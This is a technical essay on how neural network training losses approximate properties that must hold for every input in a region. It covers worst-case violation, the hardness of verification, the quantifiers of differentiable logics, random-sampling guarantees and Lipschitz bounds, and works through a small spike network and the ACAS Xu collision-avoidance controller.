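# Approximating "for all inputs in a region" in neural network training losses

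## What a claim about every input in a region asks of a training loss

A neural network is a function f that turns an input x into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights θ. Training sets the weights in small steps. In each step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a single number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step uses finitely many examples and operations.

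An engineer may want a network's output to stay below 5 for every input in some range, but no program can run the network on the infinitely many real numbers in that range. Training on such a requirement means replacing "for every input" with something computable. The usual substitutes are a handful of random inputs, the worst input a search finds, and a proven limit on how badly any input could violate the requirement.

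Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write these requirements as "for all x, P(x) → Q(f(x))", which means that whenever the input meets condition P, the output must meet condition Q. The inputs that meet P form the region R. Usually R is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input coordinate. Boxes are convenient because a program can draw a random point from one coordinate by coordinate, and can return a stray point to the box by clipping each coordinate to its limits. But a box cannot express a limit on one coordinate that depends on another. Flinkow and colleagues encountered this problem with a gliding drone whose permitted height depends on its horizontal position.

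Two examples show the range of uses. In the first, a classifier labels an image x whose pixels lie between 0 and 1, and the label should not change when the pixels change slightly. The region contains every valid image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than a chosen ε. Each image in the data set has its own region.

The second example is a controller, ACAS Xu, which is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks take as input the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. They score five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. One property that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked in *Reluplex* concerns a distant and much slower intruder. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, and the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for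 "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. The limits of the sensors set the remaining bounds of this box, which is not defined around any particular training example.

A violation score v(x) puts both properties on one scale. It is a number computed from the output at x, at most 0 when the property holds there and positive when it fails. For the controller, v(x) is the "clear of conflict" score minus 1,500. For the classifier, v(x′) is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. (A tie gives exactly 0 and counts as a pass; a small added margin removes the ambiguity where ties matter.)

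The score is continuous for the networks in question, and the box is closed and bounded, so v reaches a largest value somewhere in R. That value is the worst-case violation. If v(x) ≤ 0 for every x in R, then the largest value is at most 0 too, and if the largest value is at most 0, no other value can exceed it. Hence

for all x in R, φ(f(x))  ⇔  max over x in R of v(x) ≤ 0,

where φ stands for the condition on the output. A claim about infinitely many inputs has become a claim about one number.

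### The training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average of a prediction loss L over the data. Adding the property gives a problem with finitely many unknowns, the weights, and infinitely many constraints, one for each input in the region. Mathematicians call this a semi-infinite program. The equivalence above shrinks the constraints to a single one for each region, and a penalty can then take the constraint's place:

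minimise over θ the average over data (x, y) of  [ λ·L(x, y; θ) + (1 − λ)·max over x′ in R(x) of max(v(x′), 0) ].

The outer problem minimizes over weights and the inner problem maximizes over inputs, so this is usually called a min-max objective. The number λ, between 0 and 1, balances predicting well against obeying the property. Flinkow and colleagues train on an objective of this form. If a controller's region is the same for every example, so is the inner maximum, and averaging over the examples leaves it as one extra term.

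The inner part uses the clipped violation, max(v(x′), 0), so that a property that already holds adds nothing to the loss. With v itself, training would keep favoring wider margins even when they made the predictions worse. DL2 also uses the clipped form, translating t ≤ t′ into max(0, t − t′). It is one of the differentiable logics, which translate logical formulas into functions that can serve as losses.

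An average over the region, or a softened maximum, could also represent "for all". The advantage of the maximum is that the penalty is 0 exactly when the property holds. But this guarantees the property only if the maximum is exact and the penalty reaches 0, and training may leave a small violation if that improves predictions.

In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) analysed training against worst-case perturbations as a semi-infinite problem and pointed out that the search for those perturbations is non-convex. A non-convex function can have many separate peaks, so a search that climbs to one of them may miss a higher one. The proof that the inner maximum is intractable comes from complexity theory, since non-convexity alone does not establish it.

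### Why training does not compute the maximum exactly

Computing the worst-case violation exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether the property holds. That decision is hard for networks built from rectified linear units, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on such a network's inputs and outputs. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known method solves every instance of one in polynomial time.

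Their argument converts 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. The published proof had gaps. One step relied on a small piece of network that was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it also allows other values. They repaired the proof and showed that a single hidden layer is enough.

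A routine that returned the exact inner maximum for networks with one hidden layer would solve 3-SAT. Each of the n logical variables in a 3-SAT formula becomes an input xᵢ in [0,1], with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network adds up ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½) over all variables. The expression for each variable is the distance of xᵢ from ½, so it is at most ½ and reaches ½ only at 0 and 1. For each clause the network subtracts a term, which for "A or B or not C" is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), where a, b and c are the inputs for A, B and C. With inputs at 0 or 1, the term is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Since the subtracted terms are never negative, the output never exceeds n/2, and it reaches n/2 only where every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So the maximum over the box equals n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution.

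Deciding whether some input fails is NP-complete. The claim that every input passes is the complement, so deciding it is coNP-complete. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves coNP-completeness even for very narrow networks. One bad input shows that a property fails, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. Nobody knows of equally short evidence that would work for every property that holds.

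The difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs. If every unit passed its value on unchanged, the question would reduce to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes, and linear programs can be solved quickly. A ReLU either outputs 0 or passes its input on. Fixing which of the two each unit does again leaves a linear program, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations.

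Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, skips most of these combinations. It proved the "clear of conflict" limit for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. For one input point of one ACAS Xu network, proving that the advisory stays the same took 6 seconds when each coordinate could change by up to 0.01, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, when each could change by up to 0.1. Training would require checking every example again each time the weights changed. At four hours per example, a single pass through 60,000 examples would take more than 27 years. The four-hour proof was the slowest of the published tests of this kind, though a proof of another property, on a single network, took about 50 hours. Reluplex dates from 2017, and newer verifiers use specialised relaxations and hardware acceleration. But De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from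 Empirically-Robust Teachers*, still describes their worst-case running time as exponential in network size, and says that training typically replaces the exact worst-case loss with an approximation.

Even a rough answer is hard to compute. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) has a similar result for an additive error below ¼, on networks of width 4 applied repeatedly. Unless P equals NP, any method fast enough for a training loop will be badly wrong about some networks. The designer can still choose whether the method overestimates or underestimates the maximum.

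### Two directions of error

An under-approximation never exceeds the worst-case violation. The score at any single input in R is an under-approximation, because the worst-case violation is the largest score in R. An over-approximation is never below the worst-case violation, and it is called a sound bound when a proof guarantees this for every input in the region. In De Palma's comparison for image classifiers, the loss at an input found by an attack lies below the true worst-case loss, and a loss computed from a relaxed version of the network lies above it.

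| Estimate of the worst-case violation | At most 0 | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Under-approximation, from a concrete input | nothing follows | the property fails, and the input is a counterexample |
| Over-approximation, from a sound bound | the property holds throughout R | nothing follows |

An under-approximation can miss a failure, so training does not correct the weights that cause it. An over-approximation can include failures that no input produces, and training to remove them wastes effort and may reduce accuracy.

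The same split runs through the measures that researchers report after training. Each takes a set of test regions, typically one around each test example, and gives the share that pass:

- Sampled satisfaction counts the regions in which a random input satisfies the property. Flinkow and colleagues call it constraint accuracy and draw one fresh input per region.
- Attacked satisfaction counts the regions in which an attack finds no counterexample. Their name for it is constraint security, and their attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that raises the violation and returns it to the region after each nudge.
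- Verified satisfaction counts the regions in which a verifier proves that no counterexample exists. Regions on which the verifier gives up count as failures.

The true share of regions in which the property holds lies between verified and attacked satisfaction. Sampled satisfaction is also an upper bound, but it can be far too high. Flinkow and colleagues trained a small classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, without using the property in training. They then tested whether its outputs moved by at most 0.05 when each pixel moved by up to 0.3. Sampled satisfaction was 85.64% and attacked satisfaction was 0.49%. The property therefore held in fewer than one region in 200, and a reader who saw only the sampled figure could not have known this. After training on the property with DL2, sampled satisfaction was 98.08% and attacked satisfaction was 92.38%. The attacked figure is again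 only an upper bound, and the experiment included no verifier to provide a lower one.

Compute also needs a common unit. A forward pass computes the output from the input, and a backward pass computes how the loss would change with small changes in the weights or the input. One unit is one forward pass and one backward pass on one input, which is what ordinary training uses per example at each step. An attack with 20 steps and 30 random restarts, the setting in the MNIST experiment, takes about 600 units for one region if every restart runs to the end.

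### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with one input x in [0,1] and three hidden units. With t = 50(x − 0.5), let

f(x) = ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2),

and let the property be f(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x in [0,1]. The three ReLUs switch on at t = 0, 1 and 2, which leaves four cases.

| x | t | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 0 or less | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.52 | 0 to 1 | t |
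| 0.52 to 0.54 | 1 to 2 | t − 2(t − 1) = 2 − t |
| 0.54 to 1 | 2 or more | t − 2(t − 1) + (t − 2) = 0 |

The output is 0 except for a triangular spike on (0.50, 0.54), which peaks at 1 when x = 0.52. It exceeds 0.5 on (0.51, 0.53), so the property fails on that interval, which is 2% of the region.

The violation score is v(x) = f(x) − 0.5. It equals −0.5 on the flat parts, which make up 96% of the region, and reaches its maximum of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at x = 0.52. This worst-case violation is positive, so the property is false.

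This network's maximum is easy to find because the function is a straight line between neighbouring switching points. The maximum must therefore be at a switching point or at an end of the region, so five evaluations (at 0, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 1) are enough to find it. Froese and colleagues show that the general form of this enumeration takes time of order n^((ℓ−1)d), up to a polynomial factor, for d inputs and ℓ layers with at most n units in each hidden layer, and that essentially no faster method exists under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT. Here d is 1, ℓ is 2 and n is 3. Deeper networks can be hard to verify even with a single input. Bournez and colleagues prove that verification on [0,1] is NP-complete for deep ReLU networks with four units in each layer.

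## Which number should stand for "for all"

The worst-case violation is the obvious number to put in a loss for "for every input in the region", but many published losses use some kind of average instead. Papers often discuss this choice together with how a program estimates the number, but the two questions are separate. A program that draws 100 random inputs can average their violations to estimate the mean over the region, or take the largest to estimate the maximum. A gradient search also estimates the maximum from below, and an interval bound estimates it from above. To compare the numbers themselves, this section assumes that a program can compute each one exactly.

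### Maxima, averages and the numbers between them

Write c(x) for the clipped violation max(v(x), 0), and scale the volume of the region R to 1, so that an integral over R is an average. There are five main candidates:

- The supremum is the smallest number that v never exceeds in R. For a continuous score on a closed box it equals the maximum.
- The essential supremum is the smallest number that v exceeds only on a set of volume 0.
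- The mean is ∫ v(x) dx, the ordinary average.
- The generalised mean of order p is M_p = (∫ c(x)^p dx)^(1/p), for p > 0. It needs non-negative values, hence the clipping. With p = 1 it is the mean of the clipped violation, and as p grows it approaches the essential supremum of c.
- The log-sum-exp soft maximum is (1/β)·log ∫ exp(β·v(x)) dx. Large scores dominate the integral, and more so as the sharpness β increases. On a finite list of inputs, programs often use a plain sum in place of the average.

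The supremum and the essential supremum can differ. A function that equals 1 at x = 0.52 and 0 everywhere else has a supremum of 1 and an essential supremum of 0, because a single point has no volume. A ReLU network cannot produce such a function, since its output is continuous.

The candidates have the following values on the spike network from the previous section, where the property f(x) ≤ 0.5 fails on 2% of the region.

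| Quantity | What follows if it is at most 0 | Value on the spike network |
|---|---|---|
| Supremum of v | the property holds everywhere | 0.5 |
| Essential supremum of v | the property holds except perhaps on a set of volume 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean of v | nothing | −0.48 |
| Generalised mean of c, p = 1 | as for the essential supremum | 0.005 |
| Generalised mean of c, p = 2 | as for the essential supremum | 0.041 |
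| Generalised mean of c, p = 10 | as for the essential supremum | 0.27 |
| Generalised mean of c, p = 100 | as for the essential supremum | 0.46 |
| Soft maximum of v, β = 10 | nothing | −0.05 |
| Soft maximum of v, β = 100 | nothing | 0.42 |

The spike is a triangle with base 0.04 and height 1, so the average output is 0.02, and subtracting the limit of 0.5 gives a mean v of −0.48. The mean is negative because the negative scores of the 98% of inputs that satisfy the property outweigh the positive scores of the 2% that violate it. Clipping prevents this by setting negative scores to zero. The clipped violation is a smaller triangle, with base 0.02 and height 0.5, and its generalised mean is 0.5·(0.02/(p + 1))^(1/p).

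If a network is continuous and its clipped mean is exactly 0, the property holds at every point of the box. Suppose the property failed at some point x₀, with v(x₀) = δ > 0. By continuity, v stays above δ/2 on some neighbourhood of x₀. That neighbourhood takes up a share s > 0 of the box, so the clipped mean is at least s·δ/2, which is more than 0. The argument works for any order p, but only if the average gives some weight to every part of the box. If the average is taken over a data distribution that never produces inputs in one corner, the property could fail there and the mean could still be 0.

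So the clipped mean and the maximum agree on whether the property holds. Computing the clipped mean exactly is no easier than computing the maximum, because checking whether the mean equals 0 is the same coNP-complete problem.

The averaged form of the soft maximum never exceeds the true maximum, so it can be negative when the property fails, as it is here at β = 10. If a program instead sums over N inputs, the result is at least the largest of the N scores, but it can exceed it by as much as log(N)/β. A network that is exactly on the limit at all N inputs therefore gets a positive loss even though it passes at each one.

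The candidates differ most when they are small but not 0, as they are for most of training. A clipped mean of 0.005 suggests that the property nearly holds, even though the spike exceeds the limit by 0.5. The clipped mean also gives a smaller gradient. Lowering the output everywhere by a tiny amount reduces the maximum by that amount but the clipped mean by only 2% of it, because only 2% of the inputs violate the property.

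Extra input dimensions make this much worse. If the violation equals h on a share s of the region and 0 elsewhere, then M_p = h·s^(1/p). With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a failure that covers 2% of each input's range occupies 0.02⁵ of the box, or about 3 parts in a billion. The clipped mean is therefore about 3 billionths of h. Raising M_p to 0.9·h requires an order p of about 186, and the required p grows in proportion to the number of inputs. At such orders, nearly all the weight falls on the worst inputs, so the generalised mean behaves much like a maximum and loses most of the advantages of an average.

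### How the logics define the quantifier

Logics with real-valued truth are about a century old, and they usually translate "for all" as a supremum or an infimum. In continuous logic, a branch of model theory, 0 stands for true and "for all" becomes a supremum, just as with violation scores. Other logics give truer statements higher values, which swaps the roles. Gödel logic, for example, translates "for all" as an infimum, "and" as min, and "or" as max, while *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) translates "exists" as a supremum.

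Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, in *Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq*, note that among several known fuzzy logics, only Gödel's has a first-order version (one with quantifiers) that is both sound and complete. They reject it for training because, they say, its connectives are not continuous. That objection is too broad, because min and max, which represent "and" and "or", are continuous, though not differentiable everywhere. Implication is discontinuous. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, define it as 1 when the left side is at most the right side and as the value of the right side otherwise. A specification built only from comparisons, "and" and "or" doesn't use implication. Max does have a drawback for training, because only its larger argument receives a gradient.

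DL2 leaves quantifiers out of its logic. Its rules score a formula at a single input, adding violations for "and" and multiplying them for "or". Training then uses projected gradient descent to search the region for the input with the largest violation. The maximum violation over the region therefore stands for "for all", and the search estimates it. The DL2 language doesn't include this maximum or the search for it, so no theorem about the language can cover them.

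Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that Badreddine and colleagues described in 2022, includes "for all" in its logic but evaluates it over a finite list of values for each variable. If the formula has truth values a₁, …, a_N between 0 and 1 on that list, "for all" gets the value 1 − (average of (1 − aᵢ)^p)^(1/p), which is 1 minus the generalised mean of the errors 1 − aᵢ. A value of 1 means that the formula holds for every item on the list, but does not show whether it holds elsewhere in a continuous region.

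Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, wanted a quantifier that covers infinite regions and works with any of these logics. They objected to finite lists because a loss should approximate the unknown distribution that the data come from. Their proposal was a "minimised expected value". Let g(x) be the truth value of the formula at x, with higher meaning truer, let x_min be the point where g is lowest, and let p(x) be the probability density of the inputs. Then

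value of "for all x" = limit as γ → 0 of ∫ p(x)·g(x) dx over the ball of radius γ around x_min.

The intention is clear enough, which is to average over a neighbourhood of the worst point and let the neighbourhood shrink. But the formula does not divide by the probability of the ball. If the density is at most M and |g| is at most K near x_min, the integral is at most M·K times the volume of the ball, and that volume goes to 0. So the limit is 0 for every bounded density and every continuous g. (Ślusarz and colleagues define densities as taking values between 0 and 1, so theirs are always bounded.)

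The spike network shows the effect. In their version of DL2, truth values run from −∞ to 0, where 0 is fully true, so g(x) = −c(x) and its minimum is −0.5 at x = 0.52. With a uniform density, the integral over the ball is −(γ − 50γ²) for γ up to 0.01. This is −0.005 at γ = 0.01 and −0.00095 at γ = 0.001, and it tends to 0, or fully true, as γ goes to 0. Dividing by the probability of the ball, 2γ, gives −(0.5 − 25γ), which tends to the correct value of −0.5. The uncorrected formula also makes "for all x, 1 ≤ 0" true in DL2, because the constant −1 integrates to 0 over a vanishing ball. In Gödel logic, where 0 means false, it makes every "for all" statement false.

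Adding the missing division repairs the definition wherever the density is positive near x_min, and the result is then the minimum of g. Ślusarz and colleagues describe their quantifiers as global minima and maxima when they discuss the logics' properties, which fits the repaired version. Their experiments test neither version, since they used random sampling instead of searching for minima.

*On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning* (Capucci, 2024) gives a smoother alternative. It measures truth from 0 to ∞ and defines "for all" as a generalised mean with a negative exponent, (∫ a(x)^(−p) dx)^(−1/p), where a(x) is the truth value at x. Low truth values dominate this mean, and it approaches the essential infimum as p grows. Both M_p and the soft maximum can be derived from this quantifier, depending on how violation is defined. If the violation is 1/a, M_p is the quantifier's reciprocal.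 If the violation is −log a, the soft maximum with β = p is the quantifier's negative logarithm.

Marulanda-Giraldo and colleagues set out to formalise Capucci's definition in Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs by computer. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) described the earlier Coq work on differentiable logics as having no quantifiers so far. Marulanda-Giraldo and colleagues encode the essential supremum and the generalised mean, use the order −p for "for all" and p for "exists", and list ten properties that they were still working to prove. A later paper, *Quantifiers for differentiable logics in Rocq (Extended Abstract)* (Marulanda Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025), continues the work, with soundness and completeness among its aims. Affeldt and colleagues' 2026 formalisation introduces logics with a propositional syntax, which has no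 quantifiers.

One of the ten properties is doubtful, namely that a generalised mean over part of a region is at most the mean over the whole region. Capucci also lists this kind of monotonicity among the properties of generalised means. It holds if the smaller region keeps its original share of the weight, but not if that weight is scaled back up to 1, as a mean over a probability space requires. For example, the clipped mean on the spike network is 0.005 over [0, 1] but 0.25 over [0.51, 0.53].

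This is logically backwards. A claim about all of [0, 1] includes the claim about [0.51, 0.53], so its violation should be at least as large. With a mean, an engineer could lower the loss by adding harmless inputs to the region, without changing the network. The supremum prevents this because it cannot fall when the region grows.

### Quantifiers and conjunctions

Many properties combine several conditions, such as a lower and an upper limit on an output. In ordinary logic, "for all x, A and B" means the same as "for all x, A, and for all x, B". Ślusarz and colleagues call this equivalence quantifier commutativity. Of the six differentiable logics they compare, only Gödel's preserves it.

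With DL2, the loss for two conditions can depend on whether their violations are combined before or after taking the maximum over inputs. For example, let f(x) = x on [0, 1], with the conditions f(x) ≤ 0 and f(x) ≥ 1. The violations are x and 1 − x. DL2 adds them, which gives 1 at every input, so the maximum of the combined violation is 1. The separate maxima are each 1 (at x = 1 and x = 0, respectively), so they add up to 2. Replacing addition with max gives 1 in either order.

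Nothing but max will do if "for all" is a supremum of violations and a satisfied condition adds nothing to the total. Take two inputs far apart. At one of them A fails by s and B holds, at the other B fails by t and A holds, and everywhere else both hold. The combined violation is s at the first input and t at the second, so its supremum is max(s, t). Taking the suprema separately gives s and t, which the connective must then combine. For the two results to agree for every s and t, the connective has to be max. On a scale where higher means truer, the same argument yields min. (The conjunction of STL, a logic designed for signals over time, is an exponentially weighted combination to which this argument does not apply, but Ślusarz and colleagues list it as failing too.)

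Other quantifiers commute with other connectives. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so DL2's addition would commute with a clipped mean. More generally, M_p commutes with the p-sum (a^p + b^p)^(1/p). DL2 combines conditions by addition, which suits an average, but then searches for a maximum.

Adding up the violations before taking the maximum doesn't affect the decision about whether the property holds, because the maximum of a sum of non-negative violations is 0 exactly when each separate maximum is 0. But it can affect the size of the loss. A search for the largest total returns one input, which may violate only some of the conditions, or all of them mildly. Searching separately for each condition finds the worst input for each, but requires one search per condition.

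### What a small loss means

DL2 comes with a theorem that its loss is 0 if and only if the formula is satisfied. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) consider this of little use, because in practice the loss never reaches exactly 0. The theorem does not explain why reducing the loss from 0.3 to 0.1 should bring a network closer to satisfying the formula. They ask for a property they call adequacy, which means that a network has a low loss if and only if it satisfies the formula. They argue that satisfaction must itself come in degrees, because a yes-or-no definition gives opposite results for two nearly identical networks on either side of a limit.

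Some of the candidates have a plain meaning when they are small. If the worst-case violation is 0.1, then f(x) ≤ 0.6 holds at every input, which is a slightly weaker property of the same kind. A small generalised mean limits how common large violations are. By Markov's inequality, the share of the region where the violation is at least t is at most (M_p/t)^p. For the spike network with p = 1 and t = 0.25, this bound is 0.005/0.25, or 2%, and the true share is 1%. An engineer who can tolerate rare failures might accept that, but the bound doesn't limit how severe those failures are.

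Capucci and colleagues want the loss of a whole formula, with all its connectives, to measure how provable the formula is. The rules of their calculus combine numbers from the axioms by multiplication and p-sums to give each proof a numerical validity. The provability of a statement is the supremum of the validities of all its proofs. "And" becomes the harmonic p-sum (a^(−p) + b^(−p))^(−1/p), which is smooth for positive finite values and approaches min as p grows. As p tends to infinity, provability converges to its value in the "hard" version of the calculus, which uses min and max.

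The adequacy theorem has the form e^(−loss) = provability of the specification, starting from axioms specific to the verification problem. A loss of 0 corresponds to a provability of 1, a loss of 0.1 to about 0.90, and a loss of 0.69 to about one half. A supporting theorem, proved by induction on the formula, shows how this equality can arise. Each atomic statement is an axiom with a given value, and the value that the connectives compute from the atoms equals the provability of the whole formula.

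This gives every value of the loss a logical meaning, though a different one from ordinary truth. For p = 1, two conditions that each have value 1 combine to ½, so repeating a condition makes it less provable. The harmonic p-sum never exceeds any of its arguments, so if 1 is the threshold for truth, the combined value can fall below it when every condition is true but can't reach it when any condition is false.

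Capucci and colleagues prove the theorem only for propositional specifications, which have no quantifiers, but their leading example, robustness, begins with "for all x". So we can use the theorem to interpret the loss at one input, or at a fixed finite list of inputs joined by "and", but not the loss over a region.

If "for all" is treated as a long conjunction, the loss grows with the number of inputs even when every input passes. Over a grid of N inputs that all have value 1, the harmonic p-sum is N^(−1/p), which corresponds to a loss of log(N)/p. At p = 1 and N = 1,000 the loss is already 6.9, and it grows without limit as the grid becomes finer. Averaging removes this growth but lets inputs that pass dilute the loss from those that fail. The infimum avoids both problems, but Capucci and colleagues observe that infima do not commute with harmonic p-sums, so it does not fit the smooth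 connectives that the theorem covers.

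## Random sampling

Random sampling is the cheapest substitute for "for all". At each training step, a program draws n points x₁, …, xₙ independently and uniformly from the region R, runs the network on each and computes the violation scores. It can turn the scores into a loss in two ways:

- average form: (1/n)·Σ max(v(xᵢ), 0)
- maximum form: the largest of the n values max(v(xᵢ), 0)

Both forms under-approximate the largest clipped violation in R, since an average never exceeds its largest term. The average form requires n forward and n backward passes per region. The maximum form requires only one backward pass, for the worst sample, but the other samples contribute nothing to the gradient.

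On the spike network, the property fails on 2% of the region, so ten random samples find a failure with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Raising that to 95% takes 149 samples. Getting within 0.1 of the worst-case violation is harder because a sample must land between 0.518 and 0.522, which is 0.4% of the region. A 95% chance of doing so takes 748 samples.

Training is more likely to find a failure than a single test, because each step can draw new points. At ten points per step, 100 steps draw 1,000 points, and the probability that all of them miss the 2% failure is about 2 in a billion. But the five-input failure from the previous section fills about 3 billionths of its box, so finding it with 95% probability takes about 940 million samples.

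### What a clean test proves

Suppose the network is fixed and fails on a share p of the region. Then n fresh independent samples all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is at least ε, this probability is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). It is no more than δ once

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

If that many samples all pass, an engineer can claim with confidence 1 − δ that the property fails on a share of the region smaller than ε. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 46,000 samples. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network. Raising the confidence takes few extra samples, since n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but halving ε doubles the number of samples.

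Control theorists had bounds of this kind by the late 1990s. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, credit earlier ones to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene and to Khargonekar and Tikku. In their own version, with n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)) samples, the score exceeds the largest sampled score on at most a fraction ε of the region, with confidence 1 − δ. The bound can overstate the number of samples needed when a function has flat stretches. On the spike network, one sample is enough for ε = 0.04, because only 4% of inputs score above the flat value of −0.5.

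The guarantee bounds how common failures are, but not how bad they are. A test of 46,000 samples would miss the five-input failure more than 99.98% of the time. The engineer would then correctly claim that the property fails on less than 0.01% of the box, even though it does not hold for every input in the box.

A guarantee without the confidence level δ is possible but takes more computation. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network is safe. The method uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then divides the input space into parts. Its benchmarks include ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller.

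### Samples used in training

The derivation assumes that the network is fixed before the samples are drawn, but training adjusts the weights until the samples pass. A flexible network could pass at every training sample and fail almost everywhere else, and (1 − p)ⁿ would no longer be the probability that all n samples pass.

The simplest remedy is to draw new samples after training. Labelled images are scarce, but each new point from a known box takes only a forward pass to check. If the network fails the test and the engineer retrains it, the next test needs new samples. To allow for ten attempts at an overall δ of 0.01, the engineer can use 0.001 for each, which raises the number of samples needed per attempt from about 46,000 to about 69,000.

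Fresh samples may be unavailable, for example if they come from recorded flights. Uniform convergence can then help because it bounds the error for every network that training could produce. In the simplest case, the weights have K possible settings. The probability that any setting with a failing share of at least ε passes all n samples is at most K·(1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is at most δ if n is at least (ln K + ln(1/δ))/ε. For 10,000 weights stored as 32-bit numbers and the same ε and δ, that is about 2.2 billion samples.

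The scenario approach counts only the samples that shape the solution. It minimises a convex cost over d decision variables, with one convex constraint for each sample. A support scenario is a sample whose removal changes the solution, and *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) gives the theorem that a convex problem has at most d of them. The probability that the solution violates the constraint on more than a share ε of cases is then at most

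Σ from i = 0 to d − 1 of C(n, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

a formula that *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (2014) derives from learning theory. Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. With d = 1 the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same expression as in the test of a fixed network. Finding the smallest limit that all sampled scores obey is a convex problem in one variable, and its solution is the sample maximum. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking fixed networks, uses the scenario bound with one decision variable.

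Network training is not convex, so the limit of d does not apply. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) constructs a problem in which every sample is a support scenario, however many there are. Identifying the samples that matter can also be computationally hard, according to *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026), because a sample may matter even when its constraint is not tight.

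Paccagnan and colleagues proposed Pick-to-Learn in 2024 to keep the number of influential samples small. As *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes it, the algorithm tests the network on all the data, adds the example with the largest loss to a training subset, retrains on that subset and repeats these steps until all remaining examples pass.

A counting argument shows why this helps. Suppose a subset of k samples, with k fixed in advance, fully determines the final network. For any particular subset, the other n − k samples serve as a fresh test. There are C(n, k) possible subsets, so the probability of a misleading result is at most C(n, k)·(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With k = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01, bringing this bound down to δ requires about 76,000 samples. A fresh test at the same ε and δ requires about 460, so Pick-to-Learn makes sense mainly when new samples are hard to obtain.

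### Turning samples into a sound bound

Samples can support a claim about every input if something limits how fast the score changes between them. A Lipschitz constant L does this. It is a number such that v(x) and v(x′) never differ by more than L times the distance between x and x′. Suppose every point of R lies within a distance r, the covering radius, of some sample. Then each v(x) is at most the score at the nearest sample plus L·r, and therefore

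max over R of v ≤ max over the samples of v(xᵢ) + L·r.

The slopes of the spike are 50 and −50, so L = 50. Keeping the added term at 0.1 requires r = 0.002. Each point covers an interval of length 0.004, so 250 evenly spaced points (0.002, 0.006, …, 0.998) cover the whole region. The largest sampled score is 0.4, at 0.518 and 0.522, and the bound is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which happens to equal the worst-case violation.

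Random points cover the region less efficiently than a regular grid because they leave gaps. Hitting each of 500 cells of width 0.002 at least once guarantees r = 0.002, and about 4,600 random samples are enough to do that with probability 95%.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, a unit box with d inputs needs 250ᵈ points. With five inputs, that is almost a trillion points, and checking one region once would take about 11 days at a million forward passes per second. Placing the points more cleverly cannot make the method practical if L is the only thing known about the network, since there could be a spike with slope L in any gap between points.

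L is also difficult to determine. Multiplying the sizes of the weights layer by layer gives a quick upper bound. In the spike network, the three hidden units have input weights of 50 and output weights of 1, −2 and 1, which gives 50·(1 + 2 + 1) = 200. This is four times the true value and raises the number of grid points to 1,000. Estimating L from the slopes at random samples would make the bound unsound, because the estimate would be 0 if every sample missed the spike.

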